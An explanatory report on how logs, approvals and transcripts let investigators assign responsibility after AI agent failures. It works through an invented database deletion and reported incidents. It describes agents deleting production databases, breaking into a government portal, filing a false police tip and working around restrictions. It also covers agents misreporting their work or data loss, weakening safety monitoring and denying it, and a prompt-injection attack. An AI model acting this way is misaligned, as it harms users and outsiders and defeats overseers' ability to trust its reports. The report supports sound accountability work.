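# Reconstructing responsibility after AI agent failures from decision and tool-call logs

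## What an agent run leaves behind and who may answer for it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which can let it run commands, query databases, send messages or make payments. When an agent deletes data, misuses a credential or harms an outsider, someone has to establish what it did, when the harm could have been stopped, and who answers for it. That person works from the record of the run, which is everything that anyone kept about it, including logs (entries that software writes as events happen), approvals, configurations, and snapshots of the files and databases involved. The main part of the record is usually a transcript, the ordered text of the run with its instructions, outputs, tool calls and results.

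Ordinary software failures raise the same questions, but agents make them harder to answer. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so no programmer wrote the sequence that led to the harm. Several companies usually supply an agent's parts, so each holds a different piece of the record.

### The loop and its logs

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, runs any actions the response calls for, returns the results, and repeats until the task is finished. The model requests an operation outside itself with a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs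 anything on its own." Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision" because another program has to run the operation and could also reject it.

*From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) follows a single request through a small coding agent and finds five things that leave separate evidence: the model's output, the action in the outside environment, the returned result, the saved record of the request, and the completion notice shown to the user. This evidence can be inconsistent. For example, if the harness rejects an invalid call, the transcript contains a call that changed nothing. If a tool changes a file and the harness then fails to save its record, the change stays but the record of it is missing.

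Joshi found a worse case in a harness he built. In all three trials, when he interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. Li sensibly treats the harness's record as evidence of the interaction, but requires evidence from the tool's side for claims about effects in the outside world.

| Stage | What happens | Who can log it |
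|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A person sets the task; the harness adds standing instructions, files and earlier conversation | The harness; the servers that run the model |
| Model output | The model returns text, a tool call or both | The servers that run the model; the harness |
| Permission | The harness checks the call and may ask a person to approve it | Usually the harness alone |
| Tool run | A program carries out the call | The machine that runs the tool; any outside service it reaches, such as a database host |
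| Result and next output | The harness sends the result to the model, which continues | The harness; the servers that run the model |
| Final report | The model writes a closing message and the harness displays it | The harness; the servers that run the model |

The model's servers hold a second copy of much of the conversation because the harness has to resend, with each request, any conversation the model is to use. A saved request is a close record of the model's input at that step. The transcript on disk is less exact, since many harnesses replace older conversation with a summary once a run grows long. Approvals normally have no second copy, because the software that worded the question for the person is the only software that logged the answer.

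Where a tool runs determines whose machine can log the action. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's side. Retention depends on settings and contracts. Anthropic's *Data usage* page for its coding agent, Claude Code, states that the program keeps plaintext transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default. Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days, and some enterprise customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. For API customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that Anthropic deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. A customer on default settings who notices a loss in the sixth week after a run may find that both the local copy and Anthropic's copy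 have been deleted.

Other products offer their users less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. The survey relied on public information, so some of these companies may keep internal logs they do not disclose.

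### An invented case: the shop's orders

In this invented case, an online shop uses a coding agent whose harness and model come from different companies. The harness runs on an engineer's computer. A hosting company runs the shop's production database, which holds customers' real orders, and its staging database, where staff try out changes.

- Step 1: The engineer asks the agent to delete about 200 test orders from the staging database.
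- Step 3: The agent reads an outdated runbook, the shop's written operating instructions, which gives the production address as staging.
- Step 5: The agent finds a credential with delete rights on both databases.
- Step 7: A count returns 40,000 rows, and the agent carries on.
- Step 8: The harness shows an approval prompt that reads "Delete test orders" and does not name the database. The engineer approves within four seconds.
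- Step 9: The deletion runs on production.
- Step 10: The agent reports success.

Steps 2, 4 and 6 are routine.

The evidence is in several places. The transcript on the engineer's computer should contain the runbook's text, the count and the deletion call. The database host may have a log that shows a deletion on production under a particular credential, if that logging was on, but it would not explain why the agent chose that address. Only the harness's log of the approval records the four seconds.

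The agent's report of success in step 10 is weak evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed and attacked agents in a live laboratory for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported a task complete when the state of the system contradicted it. The shop's agent did complete a deletion, but on the wrong database, so its report is partly true and may be more misleading than a wholly false one.

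### Cause, fault and liability

The word "responsible" runs together three questions: which event caused the harm, who was at fault, and who must explain or pay.

Cause is a question of fact, and the shop's loss had several causes. If the runbook had been correct, the agent would have gone to staging. A credential limited to staging would have made the deletion on production fail. No orders would have been lost if the agent had stopped at 40,000 rows, two hundred times the expected number. A prompt that named production might also have saved the data, if the engineer had noticed. Courts narrow down such causes with the doctrine of proximate cause. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that this doctrine requires the harm to be a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence.

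Fault is a judgement about whether someone took less care than they should have, given what they knew and could do at the time. Someone can contribute to a failure without being at fault. Suppose the runbook was correct when an employee wrote it, and the addresses changed a year later. The text still caused the agent's error, but the fault, if there is any, lies with whoever had the job of updating it.

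Liability is a legal consequence, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Comparative negligence, by contrast, divides the loss among the parties according to their share of the fault. According to Yao, California's AB 316 now bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a complete defence.

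The answers can diverge widely, as in a real incident that Yao takes from the *New York Times*. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent's message caused the dispute and the user bore the cost, but these facts don't establish whether he was careless or whether the agent's makers should have required his confirmation before it promised any money.

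### The parties

Six kinds of party can come into an agent failure.

- The model developer trains the model and often runs it for customers. It shapes general behaviour, such as whether an agent stops at a surprising number, but it cannot see every use in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some risks arise only once a model meets a particular set of tools in a particular environment.
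- The maker of the harness decides which calls need approval, what the approval prompt shows, and which files and credentials the tools can reach.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use in its own work or service. Here it is the shop, which also wrote the runbook and gave out the credential.
- The person who instructs or approves is the engineer, in both roles. In a larger firm these could be two people who never speak to each other.
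- The provider of a tool or data supplies something the agent uses or relies on. The database host belongs here.
- An outside attacker may have planted text or stolen access. The invented case has none, but a transcript would look much the same if an intruder had changed the address in the runbook. Only the file's edit history would tell sabotage from neglect.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, is both model developer and harness maker when a customer runs Claude Code. The agent is not on the list because it has no money and no legal standing. Shapira and colleagues likewise reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions. In one of their cases, an agent wrecked its owner's email set-up at the request of a non-owner. They ask, but do not settle, whether the fault lies with the requester, the agent, the owner, the developers of the agent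 framework or the model provider.

Official vocabularies divide the potentially responsible parties differently. The EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* summarises it, separates model providers, system providers and deployers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, adds platform providers, tooling providers and end users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts the parties into deployer, provider and "upstream provider", which means whoever supplied the component that failed or through which the harm acted. That definition is practical, but who counts as the upstream provider depends on which component the investigator picks. It is the shop itself if the runbook failed, or the harness maker if the approval prompt failed.

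Sources disagree on who should bear final responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns it to the end user for having used the chain of services at all. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. Both positions always identify someone to hold responsible, but that user or deployer may have had no means of seeing the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works.

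### What the last tool call leaves out

If the shop's managers had only the log entry for step 9, they would see that the agent requested a deletion on production and the engineer approved it. The entry is accurate, but it implicates only the agent and the engineer. The agent cannot be held responsible, so the engineer, who approved a destructive command in four seconds, would probably take the blame.

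The shop may have to answer for step 3, because the agent followed the shop's own instructions to the wrong address, and for step 5, because a single credential opened both databases. Step 5 also raises the question of whether the database host offered separate credentials for each database, or some protection against mass deletion, and whether the shop declined them. The harness maker may share responsibility for this step too. Joshi argues that a harness should hide the standard storage places for login keys from every tool, but concedes that his own harness does not yet do so. He considers hiding secrets in a project's own files a trade-off, because it can stop ordinary work. The exact location of the credential therefore matters to any criticism of the harness maker.

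Step 7 records the agent's conduct, which bears on the responsibility of the companies that built it. The model continued even though it had a figure that did not fit the task, and the harness had no rule to stop a deletion far larger than the one requested. Whether either amounts to fault depends on how responsibility should be shared among parties who could each have prevented the loss.

Step 8 changes the picture of the engineer most. IMDA suggests that very short response times may signal review fatigue or automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has usually been right. Four seconds fits that description, but it is also ample time to read three words, and reading for longer would not have revealed a database name that the prompt did not contain. Joshi warns of this arrangement, in which a calm description appears above a dangerous command, and proposes that the harness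 show its own warning before the agent's words. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and argues that a user's failure to intervene does not break the chain of liability when the developer's design prevented the user from seeing what the system was doing. The argument would help the engineer only if the design did prevent it. If the full command, including the production address, was one click away, the harness maker can reply that the engineer could have seen it. To find out, the shop needs to know which version of the approval screen the engineer saw that day.

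## What early agent incidents showed about missing records

In the invented case, the one missing fact is what the shop's engineer saw on the approval screen, and perhaps only the harness maker can supply it. Real incidents have left similar gaps. People usually established what an agent did, though sometimes months later, but they had more trouble finding out why it acted, what else it touched and whether the loss was permanent. The best-documented cases, from July 2025 to October 2026, are not a representative sample, since each became public only through a customer complaint or a company disclosure.

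### Two deleted databases

Replit is a service on which an AI agent writes and runs a customer's software. In July 2025 its agent deleted a production database of executive contacts belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies who had been building a web app with the agent for nine days. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes Fast Company's report, he built the app entirely on Replit and used its database. Replit could therefore have held nearly everything an investigator would want, including the agent's tool calls and earlier versions of the database, while Lemkin had the conversation on his screen.

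A code freeze was in force at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it answered that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him the data could not be recovered. His posts, reproduced by LatestLY, record its claim that the rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. But the rollback worked, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes.

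A customer who believed the agent's wrong answer would have had no reason to try the rollback, so the loss could have become permanent. The guide and one attempt were enough to disprove that answer. The agent's statement about panic is harder to test, because a log can show an empty query result followed by a deletion, but not panic. Press accounts of the agent's motive rely on what it told Lemkin.

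The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report from The Register, still presents the deletion as Lemkin's claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, and nobody seriously disputed responsibility after that. According to SFist (2025), he called the incident "unacceptable", offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones.

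The second incident occurred on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and stored its data with the hosting company Railway. By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token, a stored key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data.

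When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing." The transcript could confirm parts of this account, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, but not that it had made the guess it described.

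Railway's reply, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the command and the token but differs on two points that bear on responsibility:

- **Backups.** Crane wrote that the backups had gone with the volume and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, and he spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway answered that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface, that it also keeps disaster backups offsite, and that it had since recovered all the data.
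- **Tokens.** Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and even to a single environment within a project. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

Railway was right about the backups, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both sides confirmed the recovery. Crane had described what he could see, an interface that showed no backups. His complaint about tokens is still partly valid, since Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token that can manage domains but not delete data. How far Crane should have known better depends on what Railway's token page showed when he used it. Railway is most likely to have a copy of that page, just as the harness maker is most likely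 to have a copy of the shop's approval screen.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system honoured the deletion request as it would have honoured one from a person's command line or an automated script. An entry in Railway's logs showing a valid token and a deletion would therefore not establish that an agent made the request. An investigator would need the transcript from Cursor to establish that.

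Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of whether the model's developer was also responsible. Railway changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours, a protection its dashboard already offered. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company "appears to admit some culpability". The change shows that Railway could have prevented the loss, but not that it was careless to leave the gap. 6abc mistakenly called Cursor, which made the harness, "Railway's AI code editor". Railway is a separate company that hosted the database.

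### The Medicare portal

Both customers learned of their losses quickly because they were using the agents themselves. The Australian government learned of an intrusion into one of its systems only when the agent's developer wrote to it.

The system was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal that the agency Services Australia runs for the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

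- **19 June 2026:** An internal OpenAI agent, with a task to research medical spending, tries and fails to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data. It lacks the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
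- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the weakness exists.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

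OpenAI gave notice 83 days after the breach. Unread logs account for at most 54 of those days, because OpenAI had written up the incident by 12 August. Reading the transcripts faster would not have shortened the remaining period of at least 29 days. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and complained directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own, so the dispute was more about the delay than about what the agent did.

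OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company's review had found "no evidence" that the model reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. The strength of that finding depends on how the company searched. If OpenAI's harness saved every command and reply, the company had a good basis for this claim about its own run. It could not tell whether anyone else had used the same weakness.

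Services Australia's confirmation was also limited. Its staff tested the portal in September, which could show that OpenAI's description was credible, but not what had left the server in June. To establish that independently, they would need the portal's own logs from that morning, if the agency still had them. Otherwise they would have to rely on the "supporting evidence" offered by OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

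### A false tip to the police

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. The report describes four kinds of action: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the affected organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the omissions leave outsiders unable to compare most of Anthropic's account with anyone else's.

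A case in Philadelphia is an exception because the police spoke publicly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune does not give the date when Anthropic discovered the submission, so its account does not show how much of the delay came from unread logs and how much from a decision to withhold the news.

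After the notice, the police found the submission in the website's tip records, where it was labeled as spam and had never been forwarded to them. The injured party's side had therefore held a record since July, but apparently nothing in it pointed to an AI company. Anthropic's transcript could show that the model sent the form, but much of the evidence that the tip did little damage is that it went no further, which only the site's records could show.

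Anthropic accepted that its model had acted wrongly and said it was changing its training. It described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. From the public description, a badly framed task seems at least as much to blame for the Philadelphia tip. A model told to perform invented tasks on random live pages will eventually reach a form that real people depend on. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's other response, which fits this explanation better. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained the company had kept them uninformed for months.

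### Searching transcripts nobody had read

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and more disclosures followed. Fortune counted six OpenAI reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. A later Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), reported that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. That number is a minimum, because it depends on how hard the company searches and what it chooses to publish, as well as on how its agents behave.

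Anthropic's first search for incidents in its test transcripts missed one. On 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent for the search to disclose quickly, and that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

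Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is a sensible check, but four are far too few to estimate how many incidents such a search would miss.

Review can also fail when the reviewer accepts a model's mistaken description of its surroundings. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an action. These programs would have missed the most serious incident because they misclassified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. The most useful fact for the first search would have been which runs had a live connection.

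### The agent's account as testimony

Anthropic itself made this mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. It withdrew that reading in September, writing that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said.

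The change came from a fuller study of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. In the most serious, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database. Researchers later showed the tool results from that run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, however, the model clearly recognised such a sign in its written reasoning only three times, at about 1% of its actions.

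Like Lemkin and Crane, the researchers also asked the model to explain itself. They cut the transcript at chosen points, inserted a question and collected the answers. The model often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about whether it was connected to the real internet. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect. A more informative result is that when the model had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. In those cases, at least one of the two answers cannot have matched whatever the model believed.

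These results come from unusual tests of one model and do not prove that the Replit and PocketOS agents gave false explanations. They are, however, a reason not to treat either confession as conclusive. Both agents were answering a customer who had just lost a database, and the question may have invited an admission of guilt. Agents can also overstate the damage, as Replit's did, or their own success, as some of Shapira and colleagues' agents did. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

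The agent's account is still useful. Researchers have the most experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers, so Anthropic still trusts these more than its newer methods. An investigator can treat the account like a witness statement and check each part separately. They can compare a claim about a command with the tool's own log, and test a claim that data is gone by trying to recover it, but they may not be able to confirm a claim about motive.

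The shop's engineer would face the same problem. If he asked the agent what went wrong, it might well apologise for continuing after it saw 40,000 rows. That would be accurate about step 7, but it could leave out the outdated runbook, which the agent had no reason to doubt, and the vague approval prompt, whose wording the harness showed to the engineer but may never have sent to the model. A sincere-sounding apology would then draw attention to the agent, the only participant that cannot pay for the damage.

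### Records on the other side

In each of these cases the injured party had some evidence, but another organisation was better placed to answer the main open question.

| Incident | How the injured party learned of it | What it probably had | What others were better placed to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Through its own use of the agent | The conversation on screen | Replit: the full run and earlier versions of the database |
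| PocketOS, April 2026 | Through its own use of the agent | The conversation and the token | Railway: offsite backups, the request log and the token page |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An email from OpenAI after 83 days | Server logs, if it kept them | OpenAI: the transcript |
| Philadelphia police, July 2026 | A notice from Anthropic after 81 days | The tip, with its spam label | Anthropic: the transcript and the task instructions |
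| Anthropic's fourth test incident, January 2026 | A notice from Anthropic after at least six months | Server logs, if it kept them | Anthropic: the transcript |

Paying customers could notice and trace the harm more easily than outsiders. They knew which agent had acted and whom to ask, and the missing data made the harm obvious. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were not customers of the company whose agent reached them, and they had lost no data. They learned what had happened because a developer searched its transcripts and decided to tell them. If a developer searched less carefully, outsiders like these might never find out.

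Some companies have begun to let others read their records. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. This is an improvement on a company's own summary because METR can look for things Anthropic did not think to search for. However, Anthropic entered the agreement voluntarily, and METR can examine only what the company recorded and kept.

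## What to record so that an action can be traced to a decision

A log of tool calls shows what an agent did. To trace a harmful action back to a decision, an investigator also needs to know what information the model had, which rules the harness checked, what the approver saw, and whose authority the agent was using. Much of this exists only briefly during the run, so someone has to decide in advance to save it.

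### Eight fields for one action

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a format that covers most of these needs. Their prototype writes a structured entry with eight fields for each action an agent takes. The table shows an example entry for the shop's deletion, with invented names and times. The entry covers steps 8 and 9 because the approval and the deletion belong to the same tool call.

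| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the shop's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What did the model ask to do? | Tool call `call_31`: use `run_sql` on server `orders-db-1` to run `DELETE FROM orders` |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the request, and with what verdict? | Rule: destructive commands. Verdict: ask a person. Policy version: 12 |
| Human approval | Who agreed, and to what? | The engineer's account. Prompt: "Delete test orders". Shown at 14:02:05, approved at 14:02:09 |
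| Execution | What actually ran? | `DELETE FROM orders` on `orders-db-1`, with credential `shop-admin` |
| Effects | What changed? | 40,000 rows deleted, no error |
| Context provenance | What information did the model have, and where did the action take place? | Runbook, with a hash of its text (step 3); row count of 40,000 (step 7). Environment: production |
| Code provenance | Which software was running? | Hashes of the harness, the database tool and its add-ons; the model's name and version |
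| Delegation provenance | Who passed on the task, and with what limits? | No other agent. The engineer's instruction in step 1: delete about 200 test orders from staging |

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of content, and it changes if the content changes. The shop can use the hash to check whether a surviving copy of the runbook is the one the agent read. Nobody can rebuild a lost runbook from its hash, so the shop has to keep the text as well.

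The entry is most useful when an investigator compares its fields. The intent and execution fields match, so the harness ran the command that the model requested. If they had differed, the investigator would look for what changed the command in between. The text the engineer approved was only three words long, but the command emptied a table on a particular server. His instruction concerned 200 orders on staging, but the command deleted 40,000 rows on production. The shop can use the policy version to check whether any rule limited how many rows an agent could delete.

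Context provenance lists what the model received, but it does not prove that any one item influenced the model. The environment label should come from the database host, because if the harness copied it from the runbook, the entry would read "staging" and repeat the agent's mistake.

The table adds four items to the published schema: the time the prompt appeared, the credential's name, the model's version and the engineer's original instruction. The published approval field includes only the time of approval, which isn't enough to work out that the engineer took four seconds to approve. The published delegation field covers requests between agents, but in the shop's case a person set the limits of the task.

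Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the specific action. This would make it hard for anyone to attach the engineer's approval to a different command later. But if he signed the full command without seeing it, an investigator could wrongly conclude from the signature that he had agreed to a deletion on production. The signature should therefore also cover the text he was shown, the version of the approval screen, and whether he opened any further details.

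### Identifiers that join the logs

The harness can write such an entry only for actions that pass through it. The model provider and the database host keep their own logs, and an investigator can match these only through identifiers that appear in more than one of them. Suppose the shop starts from the deletion and works backwards:

1. The database's log gives a time, a credential and the database's own session number.
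2. The harness's log connects that session to `call_31`, provided that the harness saved the session number or sent its own identifier along with the command.
3. The same call identifier appears in the model's response. The response has an identifier of its own, which the model provider may also have logged.
4. A conversation identifier connects the response to the rest of the run, including the engineer's first instruction.
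5. The approver's account name connects the approval to a member of staff.

The connection between the database session and the tool call is the easiest to lose, because a database does not normally record tool calls. Without that connection, the shop has to match entries by time, which is unreliable if the two clocks are out of sync or if several programs are deleting rows at once.

A shared credential makes the problem worse. If the engineer, a nightly script and three agents all log in as `shop-admin`, the database's log can't show which of the five made the deletion. Railway's logs had a similar limitation in the PocketOS case. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a hypothetical attack in which a developer's agent reads a public bug report containing hidden instructions, then leaks login keys and deletes the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's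 privileges, so the logs show only a series of tool calls that look legitimate.

The remedy is to give each agent, or even each run, its own credential. A credential that expires when the run ends also suits sub-agents, which a main agent creates for part of a job and then discards. Similarly, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so websites can check that the requests came from it. A site that saved these signatures would know which company to contact, whereas the Philadelphia police did not know until Anthropic wrote to them.

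Knowing which agent acted does not establish that it had permission. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on this problem and recommend keeping two separate maps, one tracing authority from the user, through the deployer and any agents, to the tool, and one tracing information from documents and tool results to the action. In the shop's case, the engineer gave the agent authority over test orders on staging, and the production address came from the shop's own runbook. An investigator who traced only the authority would find that the agent exceeded its instructions but would miss the runbook's role.

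When an agent from one company delegates work to an agent from another, their logs need a further link. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token specifying what the first agent allowed the second to do, plus a reference to the matching entry in the first agent's log. Someone also has to keep the separate logs consistent. Guidance on agent risk that grew out of an international meeting of AI scientists, companies and governments in Singapore in May 2026 assigns this job to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among the agents. That operator is well placed to record the handovers but may be a party to any later dispute.

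### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, and it has conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times and a reference to the operation that started it.

A company could comply fully with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and still have no copy of the text that misled its agent. For a call to an agent, the conventions always require only two attributes, the type of operation and the AI provider. Identifiers for the agent and the conversation are required only when they apply or are available. The standing instructions and the messages to and from the model are recorded only if the company opts in.

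OpenTelemetry covers much of the Flight Recorder's schema when its optional content is switched on. Its attribute list, *Gen AI*, includes the model's output messages, which can contain the proposed tool call, and separate attributes for the call's arguments and result. It also covers retrieved documents and the agent's version. It identifies the model better than the Flight Recorder does because it distinguishes the model the software requested from the one that answered.

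The list has no attribute for the verdict of a policy check, a person's approval or the authority that one agent passed to another. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an article in the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, also criticises the lack of an attribute for approvals and adds that nothing connects an approval to the action it authorised. A span's reference to its parent shows which operation started it, but not whether that operation was authorised to do so. In the shop's case, OpenTelemetry data could include the deletion command and the 40,000 rows, but the conventions provide no standard place for the words on the engineer's screen.

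This may change, as one proposal in OpenTelemetry would record whether a security check allowed an operation, blocked it, issued a warning or asked a person. The project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions were still in development in late August, with no official release. For now, a company can keep OpenTelemetry's identifiers and add its own attributes for policy checks, approvals and delegation. Private names work well inside one company but make it harder to compare records with a supplier that chose different ones.

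### Evidence that fuller records help

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether structured fields make a log easier to search. They planted failures in synthetic logs, then compared searches of particular fields with text searches of plain logs. Text searches returned 79 entries for policy checks and 13 for delegated actions, with only one relevant entry in each case. The field searches returned only relevant entries both times. In a scenario much like the shop's, where an agent acted on production by mistake, a text search for "staging" returned two entries, while a field search returned only the relevant one.

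The researchers wrote the failures and the questions themselves, and they compared their format with plain text logs rather than an established logging product. Their results are good evidence that fields let an investigator read fewer irrelevant entries. The researchers did not test whether fields also help investigators reach better conclusions.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It describes TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems working on research and programming tasks. Experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became unavoidable. An AI investigator, which could look through the trace and retrieve parts of it, then tried to identify both. The researchers repeated the test with parts of the trace missing.

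| What the AI investigator could see | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No details of the task and the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The runs and the method stayed the same, so the differences come from the record. Missing information reduced accuracy most in finding the step, where the full trace raised accuracy by about three quarters over outputs alone. The component is easier to guess from each part's role. Losing the inputs hurt more than losing the details of the system, which fits the shop's case. A log of outputs alone would show the agent choosing the production address but not the runbook instruction it followed, so the mistake would look like the agent's own.

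Chen and colleagues also re-examined 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier benchmark that kept only the outputs. They judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of these failures.

These failures were mostly wrong answers and faulty code, not harm to outsiders. The experts did not always choose the same step, and their first-round agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with the full trace, the AI investigator chose a different step from the experts in 70% of cases, so a full record is far from sufficient for automated diagnosis.

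Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, varied when an auditor looks. They scored 72 auditing methods, including 11 language models, at three stages.

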